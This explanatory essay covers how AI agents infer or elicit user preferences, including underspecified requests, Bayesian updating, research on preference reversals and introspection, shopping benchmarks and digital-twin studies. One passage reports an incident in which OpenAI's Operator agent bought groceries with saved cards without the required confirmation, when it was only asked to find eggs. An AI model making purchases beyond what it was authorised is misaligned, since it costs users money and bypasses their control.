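# How AI agents can learn what a user wants: asking, inferring, and the limits of each

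## What an agent has to find out, and how little it is told

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by using tools. It searches websites, fills in forms, sends messages, writes and runs code, and pays for things. People give it tasks in ordinary language, often in a single sentence, and that sentence rarely contains everything the agent needs to do the job the way they want. The agent can ask for the missing information or infer it from what it knows about the person.

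Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne, Australia, to Washington, D.C. The agent buys the cheapest ticket, which is non-refundable and has an extremely long layover. The traveller would have wanted to avoid such a layover but did not think to rule it out.

The agent did what the traveller told it to do, and it had no conflicting interests of its own. Ellis and Huang, who went on to test whether people convey their wishes better by choosing than by writing instructions, see this as a new form of the principal-agent problem. That is the economist's term for the trouble that can arise when one party acts on behalf of another. The trouble usually arises because the agent, such as an employee or a broker, has interests of their own, but in the flight example it arises because the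 principal cannot fully put into words what they want.

Errands like this are now fairly ordinary. Dent (2026) reported in September, in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, that Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. But United Airlines announced a ban on such agents in November 2026, citing security and possible conflict with federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

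### Request, intent and preference

The traveller's *request* is the sentence they typed. Their *intent* is what they want this request to achieve, including what they left unsaid. Here, they want to reach Washington by a certain day, spend no more than necessary, and perhaps avoid a night in the airport. A *preference* is how a person ranks possible outcomes, whether or not they have ever said so, and it usually lasts beyond any one task. Intent and preference can differ. Someone who generally ranks comfort above money may still intend to fly as cheaply as possible this month because the rent is due.

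A request is *underspecified* when several actions would satisfy its wording but the user would prefer some of them to others. Even a request for the "cheapest flight" can be underspecified, because people use the phrase to mean the cheapest ticket on sale, the cheapest direct flight, or the cheapest flight a reasonable person would put up with, and they seldom say which.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context are not enough to determine the actions the user intends. It distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. The same sentence can therefore be underspecified for one agent and clear for another. "Cheapest" may be enough if the traveller has a standing rule against layovers of more than four hours and the agent can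 read it. In business travel, a request to book within company policy leaves open whose policy applies, as *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) points out.

Not every mistake is of this kind. She and her colleagues also describe an agent that is supposed to request $30 from someone but proposes to send that person money instead. The instruction was clear, so knowing the user better would not have helped. In their example of underspecification, a user tells the agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays it, though the user could have meant to reject it or just be told about it.

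An agent can learn more about what a person wants by *elicitation*, which means asking them questions or having them compare options. A *clarifying question* is one about the request itself, asked before or during the work, such as whether a 14-hour layover would be all right if it saved $400. The agent can also use *inference*, which means estimating the preference from evidence that the person produced for other reasons, such as past bookings or corrections to an earlier itinerary. Economists call a preference that a person reports in words or ratings a *stated preference*, and one that an observer works out from the person's choices a *revealed preference*. The two pairs of terms do not match exactly, because elicitation can also produce choices, as when an agent asks the traveller to pick one of two itineraries.

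The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that users' explicit statements are often highly informative but sparse, which is why developers so often rely on behaviour instead. An agent with no history of the user is in a *cold start*. It has only the request and whatever it knows about people in general.

### The flight as a decision

As an invented example, suppose the search finds two tickets, a cheap one with the long layover and a more expensive direct flight. Suppose also that travellers who make this request are either price-driven or time-driven. Price-driven travellers mean it literally. Time-driven travellers want a good fare, but on a flight that doesn't take two days. Based on its experience with other customers, the agent estimates a 0.7 probability that the traveller is price-driven and 0.3 that they are time-driven.

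*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, with 0 as the bottom of the scale. The cheap flight has a utility of 10 for a price-driven traveller and 0 for a time-driven one. The direct flight has a utility of 10 for a time-driven traveller and 6 for a price-driven one, who would rather have kept the money. The expected utility of a purchase is its average utility across the two types, weighted by the probability of each.

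| | Price-driven (0.7) | Time-driven (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight, long layover | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0 |
| Direct flight | 6 | 10 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 |

So an agent that has to act at once does slightly better on average by booking the direct flight, even though the traveller asked for the cheapest and is probably price-driven. This is because a price-driven traveller who gets the direct flight loses 4 compared with their favourite, while a time-driven traveller who gets the layover loses 10. An agent that acted only on the most likely reading of the request would buy the cheap ticket and do slightly worse on average.

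The choice is close, though. The two flights are equally good when the probability that the traveller is price-driven is 5/7, or about 0.714, so quite weak evidence could change the decision. The agent could also ask, but that would use up some of the traveller's patience.

The table leaves out permission, and an agent that spends more than its user asked it to may be at fault even if its calculations are correct. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as options within one decision, and it keeps the agent's estimate of what the user wants separate from a record of what the user has authorised. Any evidence can change the estimate, but the record changes only when the system has verified that the user granted, altered or withdrew consent. Under that scheme, an agent with excellent reasons to think the traveller would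 prefer the direct flight still may not put the higher fare on their card without authority, though it could suggest the flight.

### Changing the odds

The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 are the agent's *prior*: what it assigns to the possible preferences before a piece of evidence comes in. The probabilities afterwards are the *posterior*. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For each type of traveller, take the prior probability, multiply it by how likely that type was to produce the evidence, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With θ for the type and e for the evidence:

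P(θ | e) ∝ P(e | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the rescaling takes care of the rest.

Suppose the agent sees from the traveller's old bookings that they accepted a nine-hour stopover last year to save money. Assume that 80 per cent of price-driven travellers would have done that, compared with 20 per cent of time-driven ones. Multiplying the prior probabilities by these rates gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which rescale to about 0.90 for price-driven and 0.10 for time-driven. The cheap flight now has an expected utility of about 9.0 and the direct flight about 6.4, so the agent chooses the cheap flight instead of the direct one.

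The agent applies the same rule to an answer to a question. If the traveller replies that layovers do not bother them, P(e | θ) is the probability that a traveller of type θ would give that reply. Elicitation and inference differ in where the evidence comes from and how much they burden the user, but the calculation is the same.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating P(e | θ), which requires a model of how people with a given preference behave or answer. The 80 and 20 per cent above are made up. If the traveller took the stopover because the direct flight was full, the booking is much weaker evidence of thrift than those figures imply, and the agent will be overconfident.

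The same division between prior and evidence applies in real systems, though they do not have two tidy types. Xu and colleagues describe a user's history (records of earlier interactions, feedback, demographic details) as a prior over the user, and what happens during the task as evidence of what the user wants at that moment. Tang and colleagues write out the updating for a sequence of steps. After each action, the agent revises its probabilities for everything it cannot observe directly, including the user's goals and preferences, how urgent the need is, and how much the user would mind an interruption.

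### Why delegation raises the stakes

Search engines and recommender systems have been predicting what people want for decades, often badly. Their errors usually matter little, because the person can ignore the flight with the 19-hour layover and choose another. In choosing, the person fills in whatever the query left out. An agent with authority to buy makes the choice itself, so the person no longer fills in those missing details by choosing.

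*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives three reasons an agent's errors are harder to manage than a chatbot's. Many actions are difficult or impossible to reverse, and an early one can limit which corrections are possible later. Uncertainty also compounds, because each step builds on the assumptions behind earlier ones. An agent that assumes the long layover is acceptable might book the flight, reserve a hotel near the stopover airport and move a meeting in Washington, all without checking that assumption. Finally, the agent usually goes ahead silently, leaving no record of what it did not know and giving the user no chance to step in.

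Software work has the same problem. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) contrasts it with question answering, where a wrong guess produces a wrong answer. An agent with access to a company's servers can guess wrong and delete the wrong branch of the code. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes five test cases built on everyday verbs with more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize", which can mean saving a document or sending it. No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of the five. The paper calls it "safety-by-luck" when a model overlooks the ambiguity and happens to choose the less risky reading.

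A Washington Post writer described a smaller version of the Melbourne ticket problem in a 2025 article, which the NZ Herald reprinted and the AI Incident Database lists. The writer asked Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, gave it logins for grocery services, and walked away from the computer. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to another site and bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to about $31. The writer, who had only asked it to find eggs, learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, which require confirmation before a purchase. Operator was a preview product, and agents have improved a great deal since. But the grocery accounts had saved cards, so Operator could buy eggs as well as search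 for them.

Users may have to pay for such mistakes themselves. Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) that once users have authorised an agent to act, banks hold them responsible for what it buys.

Payment companies are working on this. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Travelport, Mastercard and two other companies had an agent search for, book, pay for and ticket a real flight. The traveller approved the specific booking and the price, and Mastercard's system would have stopped the payment if the transaction had not matched that approval. A check like this would probably have caught the eggs. But because it only compares the purchase with what the user approved, it does less for the traveller in Melbourne, who might well approve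 a low fare without looking at the layover.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a partial picture of how closely people watch their agents. It drew on millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Across the company's public interface for developers, 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex tasks, where an agent has the most room to make assumptions that nobody examines.

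The same data give some reason for calm. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. But these are percentages of single actions, and booking a flight takes many searches and page loads for each payment. If an errand took 125 steps and only the last, buying a non-refundable ticket, was irreversible, its rate would also be 0.8 per cent. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where it is often easy to go back to an earlier version, while airline bookings are harder to undo.

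### Fields that have worked on the problem

People were trying to find out what other people want long before software agents existed. Decision analysts interview executives, patients or officials to obtain the utilities and probabilities behind a large decision. Economists estimate preferences from purchases and surveys, and have argued for generations about which deserve more trust. Requirements engineers try to establish what a client needs before anyone builds the software. Designers of recommender systems predict what a user will like from ratings, clicks and purchases, and some of their systems hold a conversation to find out more. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, estimate the reward function (their term for utility) that would explain the behaviour they observe. Researchers in mixed-initiative interaction study when a computer should take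 over from its user and when it should leave them alone. Tang and colleagues review several of these lines of work and find the foundations substantial but fragmented, with different assumptions about timing, feedback and risk.

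## Why people often cannot say what they want

The obvious way to find out whether a traveller minds a long layover is to ask. An agent that acts on the answer relies on four assumptions:

1. The traveller has a settled preference.
2. They know what it is.
3. They can put it into words.
4. Those words cover the cases the agent will meet.

All four assumptions hold for many everyday matters. Most people who fly can say at once whether they prefer a window or an aisle seat, and they will give the same answer next week. But psychologists and economists have spent more than fifty years looking for cases where the assumptions fail, and arguing about how common those cases are in ordinary life. The remedy depends on which assumption has failed. For example, a traveller who has a preference but cannot describe it needs different help from one who has not formed a preference yet.

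### Whether there is a settled preference

If a person's preferences are settled, different ways of asking about them should reveal the same preferences. Someone who would choose a direct flight over a cheaper one should also put a higher value on the direct flight. Economists' standard theory of choice assumes this, and they call the assumption *procedure invariance*.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the idea on 173 male undergraduates. In one pair of bets, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two pay nearly the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students picked the bet they would rather play from each of several such pairs. About an hour later they saw the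 bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one.

127 of the students, or 73 per cent, put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet over it, although someone who prefers the safe bet ought to want more money for it. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 83 per cent of the students never showed it. Carelessness does not explain the pattern, because it would have produced errors in both directions. Indifference does not explain it either, because students who reversed themselves had rated their choices as just as strong as those who were consistent.

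Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people evaluate a bet differently when they price it than when they choose between two bets. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the risk, usually by too little. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above what the bets were worth. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more.

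The pair then repeated the experiment with 14 students, long instructions and real money, and 11 still reversed themselves at least some of the time. The experimenters interviewed those 11 and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything.

A transcript of one interview shows what the exploitation looked like. The student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but he valued it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. So he should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sell that back for 401. He ends up with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and the cycle can repeat. The student understood this and laughed about it, but when Lichtenstein pressed him to fix the inconsistency, he did not want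 to change any of his answers. He said that he would not be happier playing the long shot, and that he would price it below 400 only "to make myself look rational".

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concluded from two decades of such results that people often have no ready-made ranking to consult. They put a preference together when asked for one, and the form of the question affects which considerations they use. In one experiment he reviews, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to favour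 the option that does better on whatever matters most, perhaps because that is easy to justify, while filling in a number forces them to trade one consideration against another.

An agent booking flights could have the same problem. Suppose it asks how much extra a direct flight would be worth, and the traveller says $250. It then shows both tickets, and the traveller picks the direct one even though it costs $400 more. Both answers are sincere, and it is not clear which one the agent should believe.

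Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgery and gambles. It does not imply that people form familiar preferences, such as a liking for coffee, anew each day.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran an experiment in 1979 designed to address thirteen possible objections to the earlier studies, including that participants might have behaved oddly because psychologists ran them, but the reversals still occurred. Plott later offered another reply in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), which became known as the discovered preference hypothesis. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises it as the view that people have coherent preferences but need practice and a reason to care before their choices reflect them. On this view, the odd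 behaviour of first-timers in a laboratory would be a stage that they grow out of.

There is some evidence that experience helps people discover their preferences. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds their bids generally agreed with their choices between the bets. But Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that the right amount of market experience removed the usual preference reversal and that further experience produced the opposite reversal. If people had been discovering a fixed preference, their answers should have stopped changing once they reached it. Sugden also reports that in his group's experiments, departures from the standard theory often persisted through repeated practice for real money.

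Another defence is that much of the inconsistency may be noise. People often answer the same question differently on different days, particularly when the options are close, even if their underlying preference is stable. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had people make the same choices repeatedly and inferred from these how much money each bet was worth to them. These inferred values produced few reversals, all small. When the same people stated their valuations directly, the reversals were as strong as ever. So people's choices were fairly consistent with each other, and the reversals arose mostly when people had to name a figure instead of choosing.

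For an agent, this makes comparisons between real options safer evidence than prices or ratings, but it does not show that choices reveal anything deeper than valuations do. Plott's hypothesis holds up best when people have many rounds, quick feedback and a penalty for inconsistency, and these conditions are rare in the errands people delegate. A consultant who flies every week may well have discovered what she thinks about layovers, but someone who flies from Melbourne to Washington once in ten years has not had the chance.

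When a person's answers conflict, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested relying on the one the person thinks represents them better. In emails that Sugden published, he argued that people often have a view about this. He gave the example of someone who has lost either a theatre ticket or the same amount in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. In his informal trials, people who first said they would not replace a lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, while people who considered the lost cash first decided to buy a ticket and did not change their minds when asked about the lost ticket. They seemed to regard the cash version as the fairer way to look at the decision. In other cases, he conceded, people who see their own contradiction are dumbfounded. Sugden doubts that people have a consistent "true self" to appeal to.

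### People who do not know enough to have a preference

People can also lack a preference because they do not know the subject. A traveller who has never heard of a "self-transfer" cannot say whether they would accept one. Once the agent explains that they would have to collect their bags and check in again, and that the second airline may owe them nothing if they miss the connection, they will probably form an opinion within seconds.

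Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built a model of such people called CoPref. It divides the features of a product into three groups by what a person needs before they can form a preference:

- *Search features*, such as price or size, need only a question.
- *Experience features* need examples. The person knows what they like when they see it.
- *Credence features* need an explanation, as with the difference between two fabrics.

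The same feature can be a credence feature for one shopper and a search feature for another. In the model, a user starts with preferences about a few features and forms a preference about another when the agent mentions it in the right way. Most earlier tests of agents assumed that users had preferences about every feature from the start, so an agent could do well by asking many questions. In CoPref, asking about an experience or credence feature achieves nothing.

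A small study supports the division. Its 25 participants imagined shopping for a sweater, and for each of ten features they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. These figures are generous because any written preference counted as a success. The study did not check whether people would have kept those preferences a week later or paid for a sweater that met them.

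Saracay and colleagues then turned the model into a benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent gets up to five turns of conversation, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then chooses one, judging only by the features in S. The agent scores if the user picks the target.

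The highest score any of the five models tested achieved in any area was 56 per cent, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. The best scores on films and books were 46 and 20 per cent. The difficulty was in learning what users wanted, rather than in searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but 27.6 per cent when it had to learn them in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0 per cent with users whose preferences could be learned through questions alone, and 27.7 per cent with CoPref users. All five models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. They also described their examples in little detail, often repeating what the user had already said. When the experimenters replaced these descriptions with full ones, GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

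Newer models have overtaken all five, and some of the failures look easy to fix, so the scores are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026. The design also fits poorly with the paper's description of preferences as constructed, because every simulated user has a fixed target from the start and the conversation only uncovers what that target implies. This is closer to Plott's view than to Slovic's. A real first-time buyer might come to love any of several sweaters, depending on which ones the agent showed them, and CoShop would count most of those outcomes as failures.

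### Whether people know their own preferences

Even a traveller with a settled preference may be wrong about what it is or what drives it. An agent needs to know the reasons for a choice because it has to apply them to flights the traveller has never seen. If the traveller says they chose last year's flight for the airline, but they actually chose it for the departure time, the agent will learn the wrong preference.

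Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against trusting people's reports on their own mental processes in 1977. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another study, students read a passage from a novel, either whole or without its description of a baby's messy crib. The cut made no measurable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the evidence fitted "the most pessimistic view" of such reports (quoted in Hurlburt, 1990, *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic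 Inner Experience*).

In the 2005 study *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected, then asked them to explain why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only 13 per cent of these rounds, and in no more than 26 per cent even when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many of the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

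People still know something about what they like. The faces in the study were of strangers and nothing depended on the answer, whereas a traveller who receives a ticket to the wrong Washington will notice. Agents often summarise what the user wants and ask if the summary is right. The result is more worrying here, because a person may agree with a slightly wrong summary and even defend it.

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson have mostly tried to narrow their conclusion. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person is reporting and when. People who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to, and these reports are often good evidence. If asked later why they did something, they may have forgotten the cause or never attended to it, and so they offer a plausible theory. On this view, an agent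 would learn more from a traveller who comments on flights while scrolling through them than from one who explains a booking months later.

Ben Newell and David Shanks went further in a 2014 review, *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. They pointed out that the people choosing stockings may have been right to deny that position was their reason. If they looked from left to right and chose the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the one before, they were judging quality throughout, and position only affected the order in which they judged the pairs. A 2025 philosophy paper, *Telling Just What We Know*, similarly argues that sceptics have tested whether introspection reveals the causes of the process of deciding, when it is only supposed to give access to the process itself.

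These replies considerably strengthen the case for introspection, but they are less useful to an agent. Even if the shoppers correctly reported how they judged the stockings, an assistant that took "best quality" literally would look for a difference between identical pairs. People's reports of what they like are more reliable than their explanations of why they like it.

### Finding the words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. His standard example was a familiar face, which people can pick out from a thousand others without being able to say how. He called this *tacit knowledge*, and many preferences are like it. Someone may be sure which of two hotel rooms feels right but unable to explain why.

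People find it particularly hard to express their preferences as numbers. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a person trying to say that they like 30 days of holiday 2.5 times as much as 28. Everyone knows that 30 is better, but hardly anyone thinks in such ratios. Yet the agent booking the flight needs figures of this kind, because its decision for a price-driven traveller depends on the cheap flight having a utility of 10 and the direct flight a utility of 6. No traveller will give that second figure unprompted.

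The agent can instead ask people to compare options and work out the numbers itself. Pommeranz and colleagues found that their participants generally liked methods that took little thought, but were willing to make more effort when a method let them express more, particularly about things they knew well or had strong opinions on.

People who write software for clients have long known that clients leave things out of interviews. The manager of a clinic who wants a new booking system may never mention that two of the doctors share a room, since everybody at the clinic knows it. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in requirements elicitation interviews*, studied 34 interviews between customers and analysts. They use "tacit" for anything the customer knows but does not pass on, whatever the reason. They found that confusion was often useful, because an analyst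 who stopped to clarify an unclear phrase tended to uncover something the customer had left out. An agent that resolves every ambiguity by guessing the likely meaning loses these chances to find out what the user has left out.

Much of the problem may come from starting with a blank page. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader describing the news they like. Unprompted, the reader mentions science and says they would rather avoid finance. When a language model asks about their hobbies, they add that they play tennis and read about it a lot. They could easily have said this earlier, but it had not come to mind. In the paper's experiments, people spent five minutes either writing instructions or answering a model's questions. The answers led to better predictions of their judgements about articles and email addresses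 than the written instructions did, and to about equally good predictions on a moral question, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

### Cases nobody thought of

The traveller in Ellis and Huang's example could easily have said "no layovers over six hours", but did not realise they needed to.

No one can foresee every combination of circumstances that might matter to them. A flight that varies in only eight features, such as fare, departure time and number of stops, with three possibilities for each, comes in 6,561 versions. If each feature matters independently of the others, sixteen numbers, two per feature, are enough to describe how much better or worse the alternatives are. They are not enough when the features interact. A traveller might tolerate a night in an airport alone but not with a small child, and a short connection is fine unless it requires changing terminals. People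 find these combinations easy to judge when they meet them, but they seldom list them beforehand.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside a user, includes two kinds of preference that an opening instruction would miss. Some appear only during the task, when an option comes up that the user was unlikely to have thought of. Others turn out to be impossible to satisfy. In the shopping tasks, the simulated user may ask for something plausible that the shop does not sell, and gives a second choice only after the agent fails to find the first. Similarly, the traveller might ask for a direct flight under $900 when there are none. The request would be clear and sincere, but the agent would not know from it whether to raise the budget, accept a stop or change the date.

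Questions help here too. Participants told Li and colleagues that the model's questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. But an agent can't ask about a case it hasn't thought of, and if the user hasn't thought of it either, it will first come up when the agent is about to pay.

### Answers that cost nothing

A person can satisfy all four assumptions and still give a misleading answer, because saying something is easier than doing it. Economists call the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do *hypothetical bias*. They worry about it because governments use surveys to value things with no market price, such as clean air.

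List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experiments that compared what people said with what they did when the money was real. On average, people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three, but a few very large gaps raised that average considerably. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of stated to actual value of only 1.35 across 28 studies. The typical exaggeration is therefore fairly modest, but an agent cannot tell from a user's answer alone whether that user is exaggerating by a typical amount.

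The traveller in the earlier example has a 0.7 probability of being price-driven and a 0.3 probability of being time-driven. The agent asks if they would pay more to avoid a long layover, and they say yes. Suppose that 90 per cent of time-driven travellers would say this. An agent that takes answers at face value might assume that only 10 per cent of price-driven travellers would, which raises the probability of time-driven from 0.30 to 0.79. But if 60 per cent of price-driven travellers would also say yes, because saying so doesn't commit them to paying, the probability rises only to 0.39.

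Either way, the agent should book the direct flight. Suppose it then finds last year's booking with the nine-hour stopover, which is four times as likely from a price-driven traveller as from a time-driven one. The trusting agent now puts the probability that the traveller is price-driven at about 0.51 and still books the direct flight. The sceptical agent puts it at 0.86 and buys the cheap ticket. Both agents have the same answers from the same traveller, but they decide differently because they give different weight to a "yes" that didn't require the traveller to give anything up.

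Real money discourages people from exaggerating, but it does not give them preferences they lack. The students who played for real money in 1971 still reversed their preferences.

### Which of these failures inference could repair

Inference is most useful when a person has a preference but cannot report it. A traveller may be unable to state their limit on layovers, or may sincerely get it wrong, while their bookings show that they have often accepted six hours and turned down nine whenever they had the choice. Past purchases also involve real money, so they are less prone to hypothetical bias than stated preferences.

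An agent can partly handle cases the user did not foresee. It can extend a pattern to a new flight that resembles the old ones, and it can borrow from what other travellers did. It will do worse when the combination of circumstances is new, as on a first trip with a baby.

When a person has no settled preference, more evidence may only make the agent more confident. Suppose a traveller takes the cheap flight when a website sorts by price and the direct one when it sorts by duration. Their last five bookings were all on a site that sorts by price, so they took the cheap flight with the long stopover each time. If the agent treats each booking as it treated the stopover above, the odds that this traveller is price-driven rise to more than 2,000 to one. The arithmetic is correct, but the traveller is neither of the two types the agent is choosing between. An agent that knew how the site had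 sorted the flights could predict the next booking very well but still not know which flight the traveller would prefer.

Past behaviour also reveals little about features a person has never considered. When Saracay and colleagues gave two of their models the users' histories, accuracy was lower in all three areas than without them. Stronger models might make better use of the histories, but an old purchase cannot help someone who has never gone hiking understand lug depth (how deep the tread on a boot is).

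In these cases the agent has to help the person form a preference by showing examples and explaining what is at stake, and this will influence the result. Slovic describes the same difficulty in medicine, drawing on the philosopher Douglas MacLean. A doctor who lays out the options helps create the preference that the patient then expresses. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for how.

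## What interviews and questionnaires predict, and what they miss

An agent could try to avoid these difficulties by interviewing its user at length before any task comes up, then consulting the record whenever it has to make a decision. Researchers and market research firms already build *digital twins* this way. They give a language model a person's answers to an interview or questionnaire, and the model predicts how that person would answer new questions. The person answers the new questions too, so the researchers can count how often the predictions were right.

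That count means little without two comparisons. The first is with the score a model would get by always predicting the most popular answer. When most people agree, that score can be high even without any information about the individual. The second is with how often people repeat their own answers from one week to the next. They don't always do so, so even a very good twin will fall short of 100 per cent.

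### Attitudes and traits

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, ran a large test of interviews and have since repeated it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed an existing script about their life stories and their views on society, and improvised follow-up questions. The participants also filled in the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did the survey, the questionnaire and the games again.

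The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a person's answer to a survey question. The model's input never included the answer it was predicting.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics (age, race, politics and so on) | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
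| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics were hardly better than the popular answer. The interview closed half the gap between the popular answer and the person's own consistency, and the interview and survey together closed two-thirds. That is a real gain, but it can easily be made to sound larger. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives the twins a score of 92 per cent relative to the people themselves, but the popular answer scores 75 per cent on the same measure.

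The results for personality were similar. Predictions of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, had a correlation of 0.73 with people's actual scores when the model had only their demographics, and 0.86 when it had the interview and survey. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. People's own scores, measured two weeks apart, had a correlation of 0.95 with each other.

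The interview did not need to be so long. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only to 67.1 per cent. The remaining text, equivalent to about 24 minutes of talk, preserved three-quarters of the improvement over demographics. Reducing the transcripts to bullet points lowered accuracy even less.

Part of this success comes from interviewing people about the same subjects the test covers. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, point out that the interview and the survey both covered politics, values and family background. Park and colleagues had removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. Even so, they estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave the model a basis for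 inferring it in another four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. This overlap isn't a problem for an agent, which can also ask about the subject it will have to decide on, but the results can't be applied to subjects the interview never covered.

Digital twins do much worse when the test differs more from the questions used to build them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies of twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The 164 outcomes included attitudes to hiring algorithms and intentions to share misinformation. The average correlation between twin and human was only 0.20, and the twins were modestly more accurate than a model that had no information about the person.

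The survey and the personality questionnaire are self-reports, like the interview. A person who describes themselves as outgoing in an interview will probably tick "outgoing" on a form, and may be wrong both times. An agent has to predict what the person would choose, which may not match how they describe themselves.

### Particular choices

Park and colleagues' study included economic games. In one of them, the dictator game, participants decide how to split a sum of money between themselves and another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions of their choices were off by an average of 0.27 when based on demographics and 0.29 when based on the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. The two-hour interview therefore made no measurable difference, although people's own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21.

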